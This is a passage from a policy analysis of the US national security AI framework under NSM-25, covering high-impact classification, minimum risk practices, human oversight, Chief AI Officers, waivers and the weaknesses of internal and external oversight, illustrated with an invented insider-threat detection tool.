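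That reasoning works for the alerts an AI raises but not for the threats it misses. A similar filter on intercepted messages might pass the most suspicious one percent to analysts and discard the rest, which no one would check. If it discarded a message about an attack, its output would be the only basis for ignoring that message. Because the framework's definition of high-impact uses included risks to national security, the filter would probably have qualified even if a careful analyst read every alert.

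Hysen came to the opposite conclusion about the Hurricane Score, which estimates the risk that a migrant released from detention will stop complying with electronic monitoring. Immigration officers make the decisions and are told to treat the score as one factor among many. Hysen still classed it as affecting rights because it was one of those factors. This is a broad reading of "principal", and closer to the presumption's "significantly influences". Classification also led to more testing. The review found that the department had not tested the score enough for bias, and staff then ran the missing tests and, by Hysen's account, found no demographic bias.

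A translation tool whose output feeds a watchlist is harder to classify. Suppose an analyst who can't read the original of an intercepted message relies on an AI translation to nominate the sender as a suspected terrorist. Although the tool has classified nobody, it significantly influences the nomination, and its output is a principal basis for it. An agency could argue that the message, not the translation, influenced the nomination, but the analyst knows the message only through the translation, and one mistranslated verb could make a joke look like a threat. If a linguist checks the relevant passages against the original before the nomination, the translation serves only as a lead, and the case for calling the use high-impact is much weaker.

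Appendix I lists live translation without a competent interpreter where an interaction directly informs an agency's decision. An intercepted message is not an interaction with the agency, so the appendix does not settle whether translating one is high-impact. Homeland Security classed its own translation app as affecting safety or rights, although officers used it only for informal conversations.

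The same tool would not have been high-impact when it translated foreign newspapers for general background. Because the classification applied to uses, not products, an agency had to know where the output went. That is manageable for a tool with one purpose but much harder for a general chatbot, whose answers staff can paste into any document.

### Categories that agencies could add

Department heads had to add high-impact categories where needed and publish what they added, as they had to for prohibited categories. They also had to add categories of AI that affected federal staff.

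No covered agency is known to have published a list of high-impact categories it added. This does not prove that every agency failed in its duty, because an agency that saw no need to add categories had nothing to publish. An agency may also have posted a list that is no longer on its website.

Several agencies started work on the new rules. The Department of Defense reported in its M-24-10 compliance statement that it was developing guidance on the minimum practices under both M-24-10 and NSM-25 (DoD, 2024). Hysen promised that Homeland Security would release information in April 2025 on how it would meet the national security requirements, but no such release has been found either. Homeland Security's January 2025 directive comes closest to an added list, but it names prohibited uses rather than high-impact ones, and neither FedScoop nor CDO Magazine describes it as a product of the framework.

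The intelligence agencies went furthest in their written rules. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on January 17, 2025, three days before leaving office. It required the agencies' common risk rules to include the framework's restrictions and allowed the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer to add more. Each agency had to keep an inventory of its restricted uses and report it to that officer on request. The directive did not require publication of added categories, so the intelligence agencies could have extended the list considerably without the public learning of it.

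## What agencies had to do before and during a high-impact use

The second pillar of the White House framework required agencies to follow twelve minimum practices for any use they classed as high-impact. These began with a written assessment before the agency started using the system and continued for as long as it ran. Agencies also had to look for risks particular to their own work, add practices where needed and report such changes to the National Security Adviser.

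An invented example shows what the practices involved. Suppose a department buys software to find insider threats, meaning staff who might leak secrets or sabotage systems. Once a year it scores everyone with a security clearance, using records of logins, printing and foreign travel, and flags the highest scores for investigation. The framework presumed that this was high-impact if a flag could affect someone's job or liberty. All the figures are made up:

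- The department has 100,000 cleared staff, of whom 50 (one in 2,000) are real threats.
- The tool flags 80 percent of the real threats, or 40 people, and misses 10.
- It also flags 1 percent of everyone else, or about 1,000 innocent people.
- Four analysts review the flags, so each gets about 250 false alarms and 10 real threats a year.

The tool clears 99 percent of innocent staff, yet only about one flag in 26 is correct, because real threats are so rare.

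### Deciding whether to use the tool at all

The first practice was a risk and impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, benefits, risks and data, meant to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. Suppose tips from colleagues already uncover 15 of the 50 threats each year and lead to 100 mistaken investigations. Replacing the tips with the tool would uncover 25 more threats but put 900 more innocent people under suspicion, or 36 for each extra threat.

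The department also had to consider how the tool might fail. It might wrongly flag someone who works nights during a crisis as a thief, or miss a leaker who photographs the screen with a phone, which leaves no trace in the logs.

At this point, the first of two stopping rules applied. The agency should not use the AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks". "Unmitigated" presumably meant the risks that remained after the agency had taken precautions. For example, suppose the department flags only the highest scores, and the tool then catches 30 threats and wrongly flags 200 people. Compared with relying on tips, that is about seven more innocent people flagged for each extra threat caught, down from 36, but the tool now misses 20 threats instead of 10. The framework left the department to decide how to weigh a missed spy against a wrongly suspected employee.

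The data part of the assessment covered where the data came from, whether the source was reliable, whether the data matched what the system would process in use, and how the agency would measure and limit errors. If a vendor would not share its training data, the agency had to get an adequate description of it instead. If most of the known cases used to train the insider-threat tool were exposed by colleagues' tips, the software may have learned to find the kind of leaker that colleagues already notice.

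Young had already required the data check in the civilian rules, M-24-10, in almost the same words but without the framework's qualifier "to the extent practicable". Faiza Patel, writing in Just Security, mistakenly welcomed the framework's check as an addition to those rules.

### Realistic tests and outside eyes

The second practice was to test the system in a realistic context. A vendor might demonstrate the insider-threat tool on 100 known leakers and 100 ordinary employees. At the same error rates, it would flag 80 leakers and one innocent person, so nearly every flag would be correct. The test would measure the software's error rates accurately, but its share of correct flags would be badly misleading about the analysts' work, in which 25 out of 26 flags are false alarms.

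The framework encouraged agencies to finish their testing with pilots and limited releases. A pilot on 5,000 staff would produce about 50 false alarms, enough for a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. But it would include only two or three real threats, far too few to estimate how many the tool misses. Even if the agency tested the tool on 50 confirmed past cases and it caught 40, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent.

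Under the second stopping rule, an agency should not use a system if these tests did not confirm that it performed as intended, delivered its benefits and kept its risks under sufficient control. Both stopping rules used "should", while most of the framework's duties used "shall" or "must". M-24-10 also used "should" in the same two places, but it separately required agencies to stop using any covered AI that did not meet the minimum practices. The framework required agencies to begin following the practices "before using new or existing high-impact AI". This implies that they had to stop using systems that did not comply, but the framework did not explicitly order it.

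An independent authority that had not been directly involved in developing the system then had to evaluate it, and the agency's AI Governance Board, a committee of senior officials, had to have access to the result. The evaluation was required only "to the extent practicable", a qualifier absent from M-24-10's version. The evaluator could be the Chief AI Officer, who was independent of the programmers but not of the agency's interest in adopting the system, because the officer's duties also included removing barriers to AI use.

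The fourth practice was to identify and reduce causes of unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, including by comparing the system's accuracy across demographic groups where applicable. Suppose 10,000 of the department's staff were born abroad. The tool has no access to birthplace, but it counts foreign trips, and people with parents overseas take more of them. It wrongly flags 400 of the foreign-born employees and 600 of the other 90,000. The foreign-born are a tenth of the workforce but get 40 percent of the false alarms. Their false-alarm rate is 4 percent, six times that of other staff, although the overall rate is still 1 percent.

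M-24-10 told agencies to check whether a model could use other information as a proxy for a protected trait, as this model uses travel. The framework did not mention proxies, although the comparison between groups would have shown the effect of using one.

### Preparing the people who use it

Agencies had to develop processes, including training, to guard against overreliance on AI. The department might hide the tool's score until the analyst has recorded a first opinion, or mix in old cases with known answers to see who catches the mistakes. A later section covers experiments on how well such measures work. The insider-threat analysts could also develop the opposite habit and, after a hundred false alarms in a row, dismiss the next flag unread. The framework arguably covered this too, because it mentioned other human factors that could lead to "insufficient human decision-making".

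The sixth practice required agencies to train and assess the system's operators. Operators had to know the limits, risks and expected failures of the particular product, and have a general idea of how it worked. This was more specific than M-24-10, which required product-specific training but did not list what it should contain. For the insider-threat tool, the most useful fact to teach operators is that about one in 26 flags is correct.

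The official who suspends someone's clearance may never open the software, and so may not count as an operator. The framework's fourth pillar partly addressed this gap by also requiring training standards for supervisors and "consumers of AI outputs."

### What the human oversight clause left open

The framework's main clause on human oversight required agencies to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions and actions based on AI. This had to include clear human accountability for those decisions and actions, and appropriate processes for referring matters to senior leaders for approval. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) described the governance section of NSM-25 as focused on keeping a human involved in decisions, but the clause was looser than that description suggests.

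"Consideration" suggests someone looks at the individual case, while "oversight" can mean supervising the system as a whole. The "and/or" let an agency choose either. The clause also did not specify who had to review what, for how long, or with what power to overrule the software.

Because of these omissions, agencies could have run very different insider-threat programs. In one, an analyst reads the underlying records for each flag and can close the case, and nobody loses access to classified files until a second official agrees. In another, the software suspends access automatically, and a manager who is formally accountable for the program reads a monthly summary. The second program seems to rest on a poor reading of "appropriate", but the clause did not clearly rule it out.

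Time is a practical problem even in the better program. Each analyst gets about 260 flags a year. If a proper review takes a full day, an analyst who takes weekends and leave can't finish them in a year. If the department allows an hour per flag, the job takes less than seven weeks, but the analyst can do little more than skim. With the stricter cutoff, each analyst gets about 58 flags and can spend several days on each. The department's choice of cutoff would therefore affect the quality of human oversight at least as much as the clause did.

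Making reviewers accountable without giving them authority can also make matters worse. An analyst who clears a real spy may lose their career but faces no penalty for referring an innocent colleague to investigators. Naming that analyst as the accountable person strengthens the incentive to accept the software's output. The clause would have worked better if it had also required that reviewers be free to disagree.

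There was a reasonable case for vague wording. High-impact uses ranged from asylum files to malicious software that rewrites its own code, and no single rule about signatures or minutes per case would suit them all. Young handled the same difficulty somewhat better in M-24-10. Civilian agencies still chose the details, but they had to identify in advance which decisions AI could not make without additional human oversight. Where a person could not step in quickly enough, the system needed a fail-safe to limit the harm.

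Departments were supposed to give the detail for national security systems in guidance to their own components. In NSM-25, the White House (2024) told department heads to review that guidance every year and publish it where feasible.

### Once the tool was running

Agencies had to give operators and other staff protected channels for reporting "unsafe, anomalous, inappropriate, or prohibited uses". For example, an analyst might notice that the tool keeps flagging people who have filed complaints with the inspector general. This could be a quirk of the data, or a manager could be using the software to find critics. The second use might fall under one of the framework's bans. The channels were internal to the agency, although the framework separately required agencies to update their whistleblower procedures for AI.

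Agencies also had to monitor and test the system regularly, check whether their precautions still worked, and make the results available to the operators. Suppose the department allows more remote work and late-night logins become normal. The false-alarm rate rises to 2 percent, and each analyst has about 500 false alarms to clear. Unless the analysts see the new figures, they may not realize that each flag is only about half as likely to be correct as before.

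Missed threats are much harder to monitor. With the original cutoff, 10 real threats remain among the almost 99,000 people the tool did not flag. If investigators checked 1,000 of those people at random, they would have roughly a nine-in-ten chance of finding no threat, and the department would learn almost nothing from that result about whether the tool works. It would have to rely on simulated leaks or on cases that came to light in some other way.

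The framework required periodic human reviews, "at appropriate intervals", of how the context, risks, benefits and needs had changed. M-24-10 required a review at least once a year and after any significant change, and each review had to include renewed testing and involve officials who did not develop or run the system. A national security agency could have adopted the same schedule or decided that a review every three years was appropriate.

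If monitoring or a review found new risks, the framework required agencies to reduce them "as appropriate". M-24-10 went further and required agencies to stop using the AI as soon as practicable if they could not reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The framework's two stopping rules applied to the initial assessment and testing. If a system deteriorated later, an agency that took its periodic reviews seriously would presumably have weighed the benefits and risks again, but the framework did not expressly require it to switch the system off if the risks outweighed the benefits.

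Finally, agencies had to maintain processes for senior leaders to approve uses of AI that posed significant risks, could damage the country's reputation or foreign policy, or could affect international norms. This practice concerned whole uses more than individual decisions. Extending the insider-threat tool to officers on loan from an allied country would be a good candidate for this approval, since a false accusation could cause a diplomatic incident. The framework did not specify how senior the approving official had to be.

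### Extra safeguards for federal staff

For AI that affected federal personnel, agencies had to follow the twelve practices and four more:

- consult the workforce and its representatives about the design and use of the system, as appropriate;
- notify people that AI would affect them and obtain their consent, as appropriate;
- notify anyone about whom AI had informed an adverse employment-related decision, as consistent with law and policy;
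- provide timely human consideration and a possible remedy to anyone who disputed a decision informed by AI, where practicable and lawful.

Agencies had to obtain consent only "as appropriate", so a department could refuse to let potential leakers opt out of a search for leakers. Covington's legal summary, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), leaves out this qualifier and lists consent as something that agencies must obtain.

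The notice rule fits the insider-threat tool well, because the framework listed loss of access to classified information as an example of an adverse decision. Suppose the department suspended the access of 100 wrongly flagged people during its investigations, and 70 of them were federal employees. The department should have told those 70 that AI had informed the decision, unless law or policy required secrecy. They could then have asked for a person to consider their case. The framework did not require that this person be someone other than the original reviewer, or that the department tell employees how often the tool's flags were wrong.

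The remaining 30 are contractors. The framework's definition of this category did not mention contractors, although they may hold the same clearances as the others and work alongside them. On the most natural reading, the framework gave a contractor who lost access because of the same flag no right to notice or a human appeal.

It is also unclear what the other 900 wrongly flagged people would have learned. If analysts read an employee's records for a week and then closed the case, the department could have said it had made no adverse decision.

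### What the public did not get

The framework gave members of the public affected by a high-impact use no equivalent of the four staff safeguards. If software helped put a traveler on a watchlist, the agency did not have to disclose this or offer an appeal to a human. The framework did suggest that oversight officials ensure adequate procedures for complaints about AI, but people who did not know about a system would rarely use them.

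The ACLU's Patrick Toomey objected in Just Security that the new policy, unlike the civilian rules, had no provisions on notice and redress for individuals. He was right, except that he overlooked the safeguards for staff. Toomey accepted that the timing and content of notice might differ in national security cases, but argued that this was no reason to drop it. M-24-10 had kept notice while allowing for such differences, recognizing that an agency might have to delay it during an active investigation, for example until shortly before a trial.

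The July 2024 letter from the Brennan Center and other civil society groups had also asked the administration to match M-24-10's standards for assessment, testing and oversight. The framework covered nearly all the same subjects, usually in weaker terms:

| Subject | M-24-10 | The framework |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Required | Required "to the extent practicable" |
| Human review of a running system | At least yearly and after significant changes | At "appropriate intervals" |
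| Limits on AI acting alone | Agencies had to identify decisions that needed more human oversight | "Appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" |
| New risks that precautions could not make acceptable | Stop using the AI as soon as practicable | Reduce them "as appropriate" |
| Notice of adverse decisions | For people affected by AI that had an impact on rights | For federal staff only |
| Human appeal | For the same people, where practicable | For federal staff only, where practicable |
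| Opting out in favor of a human | Where practicable, but not in criminal investigations | None for the public |

The framework was stricter than M-24-10 in one respect. M-24-10 exempted intelligence agencies from its minimum practices and only encouraged them to comply. The framework made its own minimum practices mandatory for AI in those agencies' national security systems.

The civilian rules then became weaker too. The Office of Management and Budget replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which adopted the term "high-impact AI" that the framework already used. Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two civilian memoranda in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* and found that the new one dropped individual notice and the right to opt out, but kept human oversight, appeals and the rule that agencies must stop using AI that does not comply. Friedler had contributed to M-24-10, but the comparison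 is not partisan, since its main finding is how much the Trump administration retained. The ACLU also noted that notice was dropped and that appeals and human oversight remained.

Oddly, this meant that under the framework federal employees were still supposed to learn when AI in a national security system had informed a decision against them, even though people whom civilian agencies refused benefits no longer had an express right to the same information under M-25-21. This difference lasted until Trump rescinded the framework in June 2026.

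### A deadline in April 2025

Agencies had 180 days to begin following the twelve practices and the staff safeguards. The deadline, April 22, 2025, fell under the new administration. M-24-10 had given civilian agencies about eight months and let them request up to another year. The framework had no process for extensions, so an agency that was not ready could comply only by stopping the use or obtaining a waiver.

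The schedule was awkward even without a change of president, because the department heads' guidance on how to carry out the practices was due on the same day as the practices. A department that used all the time it had would have given its analysts their instructions on the day they were supposed to be following them.

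## Chief AI Officers, waivers and reporting

Only an agency's Chief AI Officer could grant a waiver. Covered agencies without such an officer had 60 days, until December 23, 2024, to appoint one. Agencies that had already named an officer under M-24-10 could keep the same person.

Biden also ordered the Chief AI Officers of eleven departments and agencies to form a coordination group within 45 days, about two weeks before the deadline for appointing the last of them. The officers from Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) were to co-chair it. The group was to align the agencies' rules for approving, buying and testing AI, but it had no part in granting waivers.

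### An advocate who also enforced the rules

NSM-25 made the Chief AI Officer primarily responsible for managing the agency's use of AI, promoting AI innovation and managing the risks. The framework expanded this into eighteen duties. The officer had to keep the inventory of high-impact uses, oversee compliance, and set up controls so that the agency used only AI that met the rules. The officer also had to remove barriers to AI, recommend where to invest in it, and advocate its benefits inside the agency and to the public.

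An officer who both promotes AI use and enforces the rules sees a team's plans early, when a missing test is easy to add. One who only enforced the rules might hear about a project after the agency had paid for it. But the two jobs conflict when a popular project fails its test, because the officer may have spent a year persuading colleagues to adopt the tool and must then tell them to stop or sign a waiver.

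Each agency also had to set up an AI Governance Board by the same December date. The board had to include the senior officials for information technology, cybersecurity, data, privacy and civil liberties, acquisition, budget, law and the agency's main mission. It had to meet often enough to check continually that AI was "performing as intended". The Chief AI Officer either chaired the board or chose its chair, which made the board less able to counterbalance the officer. In civilian agencies, M-24-10 had given the chair to the deputy secretary, who outranked the Chief AI Officer. Some departments may have kept that stronger arrangement, because the framework let agencies rely on existing boards.

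### Who held the post

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer filled the Chief AI Officer role at the Department of Defense. Radha Plumb held the post when Biden signed NSM-25. Douglas Matty followed in 2025 and left later that year for the Golden Dome missile defense project, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley Emerges as Top Candidate for Pentagon CDAO Role*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then chose Cameron Stanley and announced the appointment in a speech at SpaceX, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services and had earlier been chief data officer on the Pentagon's intelligence side.

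The official biographies of both men, CDAO's *Dr. Douglas (Doug) Matty* and CDAO's *Leadership*, say that each led "the acceleration" of the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI. That covers only the half of the framework's post that involves promoting AI. A biography is weak evidence of how someone handles waivers, but these do show which half of the job the department wanted to publicize.

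The emphasis was similar at lower levels. Matishak (2026) reports in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* that Cyber Command, which runs the military's digital operations, created its own chief AI officer position in 2025 to lead its part of the Pentagon's push to adopt AI. The command's budget request for one AI program rose from $5 million to $138 million in a year.

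John Beieler, Avril Haines's top adviser on science and technology, was the intelligence community's first Chief AI Officer. When Federal News Network's *S&T official picked to lead intelligence community's AI work* announced the appointment in 2024, he was already leading a council of chief AI officers from all eighteen intelligence agencies. The council met every two weeks, reported directly to Haines, and was drafting the community's first directive on AI. Beieler told The Washington Times (2024) that the directive should last regardless of who ran the government the following year.

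Individual intelligence agencies had their own Chief AI Officers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery, gave the post to Mark Munsell, who also ran its data and digital innovation directorate. His new duties included recommending AI projects, making an inventory of them and setting rules for their responsible use. An official with both jobs could easily have to decide on a waiver for a system from their own directorate, and the framework did not require someone else to make that decision.

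### How a waiver worked

Suppose an embassy comes under threat, and an intelligence agency wants to use AI to sort intercepted messages in a local dialect and identify people who may be planning an attack. The framework presumed such a use to be high-impact. Testing the model on realistic messages would take six weeks, but the attack may come within days.

The Chief AI Officer first had to define the waiver, which could excuse "a specific AI application or component" from one or more minimum practices. The officer could therefore excuse one language model from realistic testing, but not all the agency's language software at once. The other eleven practices would still apply to that model, so the agency would have to train the analysts using it and make sure that people considered or oversaw decisions based on its output.

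The next requirement was a written determination based on a risk assessment specific to the system and its context. Anyone seriously assessing the embassy model would have to admit that nobody knew how often it mistook jokes in this dialect for threats. A general statement that the agency trusted the vendor would not have been enough.

The officer also had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials". Read literally, this meant the officer could have consulted the head of information technology instead of the privacy staff, which weakened the requirement considerably. The framework also did not require the consulted officials to agree.

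The determination then had to find that following the practice would do one of three things:

- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations";
- cause "exceptionally grave damage to national security".

The first ground could apply when a safeguard was itself intrusive. To compare a model's accuracy across ethnic groups, for example, an agency might have to find out the ethnicity of thousands of people and link it to their messages, which it would otherwise never do. The last ground borrowed the wording that defines top secret information, and might have covered an outside evaluation that could expose a unique source. Most requests would probably have relied on the second ground, as the embassy case would. Almost any delay impedes some operation, and the White House did not define "unacceptable" or "critical".

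All three grounds for a waiver concern the harm done by following a practice, so the officer did not have to find that the AI was safe enough without it. The risk assessment should have addressed that, but the framework set no level of risk at which the officer had to refuse a waiver. Waiving realistic testing also appears to have suspended the stopping rule attached to that testing.

Once satisfied that a waiver was justified, the Chief AI Officer had to make the decision personally, because the framework barred delegation. The officer then had to report the waiver to the agency's leadership immediately and to the department head and the National Security Adviser within three days, giving its scope, justification and supporting evidence. The Defense Department and ODNI could combine their components' reports into one for the adviser.

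The notices did not require approval, so the agency could have started using the embassy model the same afternoon. Superiors could presumably have ordered the officer to reverse the decision, but they had no duty to review it. The notices also had to go to both the department head and the National Security Adviser, who are normally two different people. From May 2025, Marco Rubio was both Secretary of State and acting National Security Adviser, so he would have received both notices of a State Department waiver.

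### Expiry, renewal and revocation

A waiver could last up to one year. The Chief AI Officer could revoke it at any time and had to reassess it if the system's conditions or context changed significantly, for example because a threat to an embassy had passed. The officer also had to review all waivers annually and decide whether to reauthorize each one.

If the threat continued, though, the waiver could have lasted the full year, even though the missing test took only six weeks. The framework limited how long a waiver could last but did not tie its length to the reason for it. A stricter rule would have let the agency use the model before testing it but required it to do the testing while the waiver was in effect.

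The same officer could also renew a waiver every year, with no limit on the number of renewals. The duty to notify the National Security Adviser applied when the officer granted or revoked a waiver but didn't mention renewals, so an agency could have argued that only the first year required a notice. That argument would have been strained, since renewing a waiver amounts to granting it again, but the drafters could have prevented it by adding renewals to the notification requirement.

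### What a waiver could not excuse

Chief AI Officers could waive the minimum practices but not the nine prohibitions. This limit mattered most where a prohibition contained requirements similar to the practices. For example, an agency could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the tool was rigorously tested and trained personnel oversaw it. If a Chief AI Officer waived the testing practice for such a tool, the agency would still have had to test it under the prohibition. Weapons with autonomous functions had a separate waiver process under Directive 3000.09.

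Where no ban applied, as with labeling someone a terrorist threat, the Chief AI Officer could waive the human oversight practice. A careful officer would rarely have done so, but the central human safeguard for high-impact AI had only the same legal protection as the rule on documenting training data.

The framework is less clear on whether the officer could waive the four extra safeguards for federal staff, such as notice of an adverse decision. The waiver clause covered "minimum-risk management practices", but the framework listed the staff safeguards under a separate heading, as additional procedures. An employee could fairly have argued that these safeguards were not waivable, but not in court, because the framework created no enforceable rights.

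### A different signature in the intelligence agencies

Haines's directive of January 17, 2025, which Beieler's council had drafted, changed this procedure. The framework had given Chief AI Officers the power to issue waivers and barred them from delegating it, but ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists issuing waivers among the duties of agency heads. Moving the decision up to an agency's head is not delegation in the usual sense, and it arguably made the decision more serious, but it also gave the decision to someone with less time to read a technical risk assessment.

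Reporting was tighter in that agencies had to tell the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer about every waiver within three days of issuing or renewing it. This closed the gap on renewals unless the officer directed otherwise. The officer then had to make the waivers available to ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer, so a privacy official outside the agency could see each one, but only after it had taken effect.

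Other parts of the directive went beyond the framework on human oversight. Intelligence staff had to be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" an AI system's recommendations when appropriate, which the framework's oversight clause did not provide for. Agencies had to audit their AI periodically and enter each model in a central registry once ODNI had designated one. They also had to tell recipients when AI had produced or "substantially influenced" the data they received, unless secrecy or operational needs prevented it. This requirement was much broader than the framework's ban on unlabeled reports based solely on AI.

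The directive outlasted the administration, as Beieler had hoped. ODNI later made technical amendments to reflect Trump's orders against diversity programs but left the waiver rules and the references to NSM-25 in place. The directive was still on ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026.

### Inventories, reports and complaints

Besides waiver notices, each covered agency had to compile an annual inventory of its high-impact uses, including those operating under waivers, and send it to the National Security Adviser. The inventory had to describe each use's purpose, expected benefits and risks, and how the agency was managing those risks.

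Each agency also had to have officials who oversaw privacy, civil liberties, transparency and safety in its use of AI. They reported directly to the agency head or principal deputy, which kept them out of the Chief AI Officer's chain of command. Department heads had to give them enough information, training and money to do the work. These officials had to report on their oversight at least once a year, in unclassified form as far as practicable.

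| Record | Who had to receive it | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that an officer had granted or revoked a waiver | Agency leadership, department head, National Security Adviser | Nothing required |
| Scope, justification and evidence for every waiver, in the privacy officers' annual report | Recipients of that existing report | Whatever secrecy allowed |
| Inventory of high-impact uses | National Security Adviser | Nothing required |
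| Report on AI oversight | At least the agency head | Whatever classification and law allowed |
| Number of waivers, total and active | The public | A yearly figure |

The privacy officers' reports were the main way for information about waivers to leave the executive branch. A 2007 law already required these officers in the main security departments to report regularly to committees of Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal watchdog. The framework added the details of every waiver to those reports, which let Congress learn about waivers without creating a new duty to notify it.

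Faiza Patel, in Just Security, called this requirement "potentially important" but reserved judgment. Past reports of this kind had often been sanitized and short on detail, perhaps because agency leaders vetted them. Patel also expected that an overly broad reading of the exception for intelligence sources and methods could remove more detail. These concerns seem justified, because an agency with a waiver for a sensitive program would have had a legitimate reason to withhold the very facts readers needed.

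The framework gave complaints a weaker basis than reports. It listed tasks that "should be considered" for oversight officials, including ensuring there were procedures to investigate and redress complaints, accepting anonymous complaints where appropriate, and reporting misuse of AI to agency leaders and the Chief AI Officer. An agency could apparently have considered these tasks and assigned only some of them. Under the framework, confidentiality would not extend to significant misconduct, such as breaking the law, so a complainant who had taken part in the misconduct could not count on the official to keep it confidential.

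The framework required agencies to update their whistleblower procedures "as appropriate" so that everyone using AI in national security systems, or otherwise for military and intelligence purposes, could report harm to civil liberties, privacy or safety to an oversight official. The requirement did not create a new penalty for managers who retaliated, so an analyst who reported a questionable waiver would have had to rely on existing legal protections.

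### The yearly waiver count

The Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and, "as appropriate", other department heads had to publish an unclassified total of their waivers each year and state how many were active. The framework did not set a date for the first count or specify where to publish it. The minimum practices took effect in April 2025, so a count covering their first full year was not possible until April 2026, less than two months before Trump rescinded the framework.

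In July 2026, the intelligence community's public page on AI, an obvious place to publish its waiver count, listed neither a waiver count nor an inventory. It listed four documents: the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, a set of ethics principles, interim guidance on large general-purpose models, and the White House framework itself, which was no longer in force. An agency may have published a count or an inventory elsewhere, though no agency was required to publish its inventory.

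Even if the number of waivers had been reported promptly, it would have revealed little. Four active waivers might have excused four minor tools from a documentation rule, or removed human oversight from a watchlist covering millions of people. Because each waiver required a written assessment and reports to three levels of government, a low number might have meant only that an agency had classified its systems narrowly to avoid attention.

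The waiver count would have been much more useful if it had been broken down by practice. An adversary would learn almost nothing useful from a breakdown such as "two waivers of human oversight, nine of independent evaluation", but Congress could use it to ask specific questions.

### The self-policing objection

Several of the experts in Just Security shared the ACLU's objection that the agencies would be policing themselves. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, focused on waivers, which Rosen said unsurprisingly showed that the executive branch was "not tying its hands". Rosen said that a mandatory external oversight board was missing and that whistleblower protection was "hardly a substitute". Rosen saw a problem if the intelligence agencies both ran the waiver process and judged their own performance.

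Ashley Deeks argued that outsiders matter more in overseeing national security AI than in ordinary government because AI systems are hard to understand even for their users, and security agencies run them in secret. Deeks calls this a "double black box". Officials who must justify a decision to people "somewhat removed from the fray" are more likely to make one they can defend. Deeks wanted a high bar for waivers and noted that NSM-25 required no reports to Congress.

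Deeks also allowed that the new internal Governance Boards and coordination group might be enough, since they could make officials justify their decisions to one another. The framework's details make this less likely for waivers, because the Chief AI Officer chaired the board or picked its chair, and neither body had a formal role in approving waivers. The coordination group consisted mainly of other Chief AI Officers, who had the same mixed duties and might need waivers of their own. Such peers can be good at spotting technical mistakes, but they have less reason to object when a colleague grants exemptions too easily.

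Patel had doubts about the oversight offices. Homeland Security had a privacy office and a civil rights office, but according to Patel, neither had stopped abuses such as religious profiling or the compiling of intelligence reports on journalists. Patel blamed weak legal authority and a lack of support from leaders. The framework addressed the lack of support, at least on paper, by requiring adequate funding and direct access to the agency head. It did not give privacy officers the power to block a system or a waiver, so an agency head could ignore their advice.

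### The case for keeping control inside

The argument for internal control starts from the need for secrecy, because each additional person who reads a waiver for a classified program might leak it or become a target for foreign spies. A waiver's supporting evidence could be especially damaging, since it explains where a system is weak. For example, an adversary who learned that the embassy model had not been tested in a particular dialect would know to use that dialect.

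Agencies may also need waivers quickly. An outside board that meets monthly can't help an agency with three days to protect an embassy, and officials who expect to wait may reclassify the system instead of asking for a waiver. Officials inside the agency also know the mission, and the president, who is ultimately responsible for military operations, can dismiss them. The framework at least ensured that a particular official made each decision and put the reasons in writing.

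This is a good argument for letting waivers take effect without outside approval, but a much weaker one against outside review afterwards. The government already shows its most sensitive programs to outsiders with security clearances, including the congressional intelligence committees and the judges who approve foreign intelligence surveillance. A cleared outside reviewer could have read the embassy waiver a week later without causing any delay.

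The White House could also have separated the roles inside each agency with little loss of secrecy. It could have required the privacy officer, who in most cases already had clearance, to sign a waiver or record an objection, and required the agency head to approve a second renewal. These changes would have made it harder for one enthusiastic official to exempt a favored system indefinitely, though they would not have satisfied Rosen, who wanted external oversight.

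### Independent checks after January 2025

Patel had suggested that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could serve as a model, or even a forum, for outside oversight of national security AI. The board was already examining AI within its remit and receiving the privacy officers' reports. In January 2025, three months after Patel wrote, Trump removed its Democratic members, which left it with one member out of five and no quorum. The board continued some work, and that September it announced its finding on the intelligence agencies' surveillance policies. But a board whose members the president can dismiss without giving a reason offers less protection against the president's own agencies.

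Two of the dismissed members sued, and their case was still pending in November 2026. That month, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) argued for the board's independence and warned that the outcome of the case could affect other agencies.

Inspectors general could also examine waivers. They have statutory powers to audit their departments and investigate complaints, so they did not need authority from the framework. In late January 2025, Trump dismissed about seventeen of them, including those at Defense and State, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. *The Anti-Corruption Tracker* (Schulkin, Markopoulos and Nir, 2026) keeps a running record of the wider loss of oversight inside the executive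 branch.

The offices themselves mostly remained. ODNI's May 2025 organization chart (ODNI, 2025) still showed an inspector general and a chief of civil liberties, privacy and transparency for the intelligence community, and in January 2026 ODNI listed Christopher Fox as inspector general. Officials in these offices can still do useful work after a purge, but they have seen what happened to colleagues elsewhere, which discourages them from challenging a waiver the White House favors.

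The internal checks had a similar weakness, because they all ended with officials the president could dismiss at will. *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025) pointed out that Trump could informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of NSM-25 long before he did so formally. In that case, the inventories and waiver notices would not have reached the National Security Adviser, who had no duty to tell anyone else they were missing.

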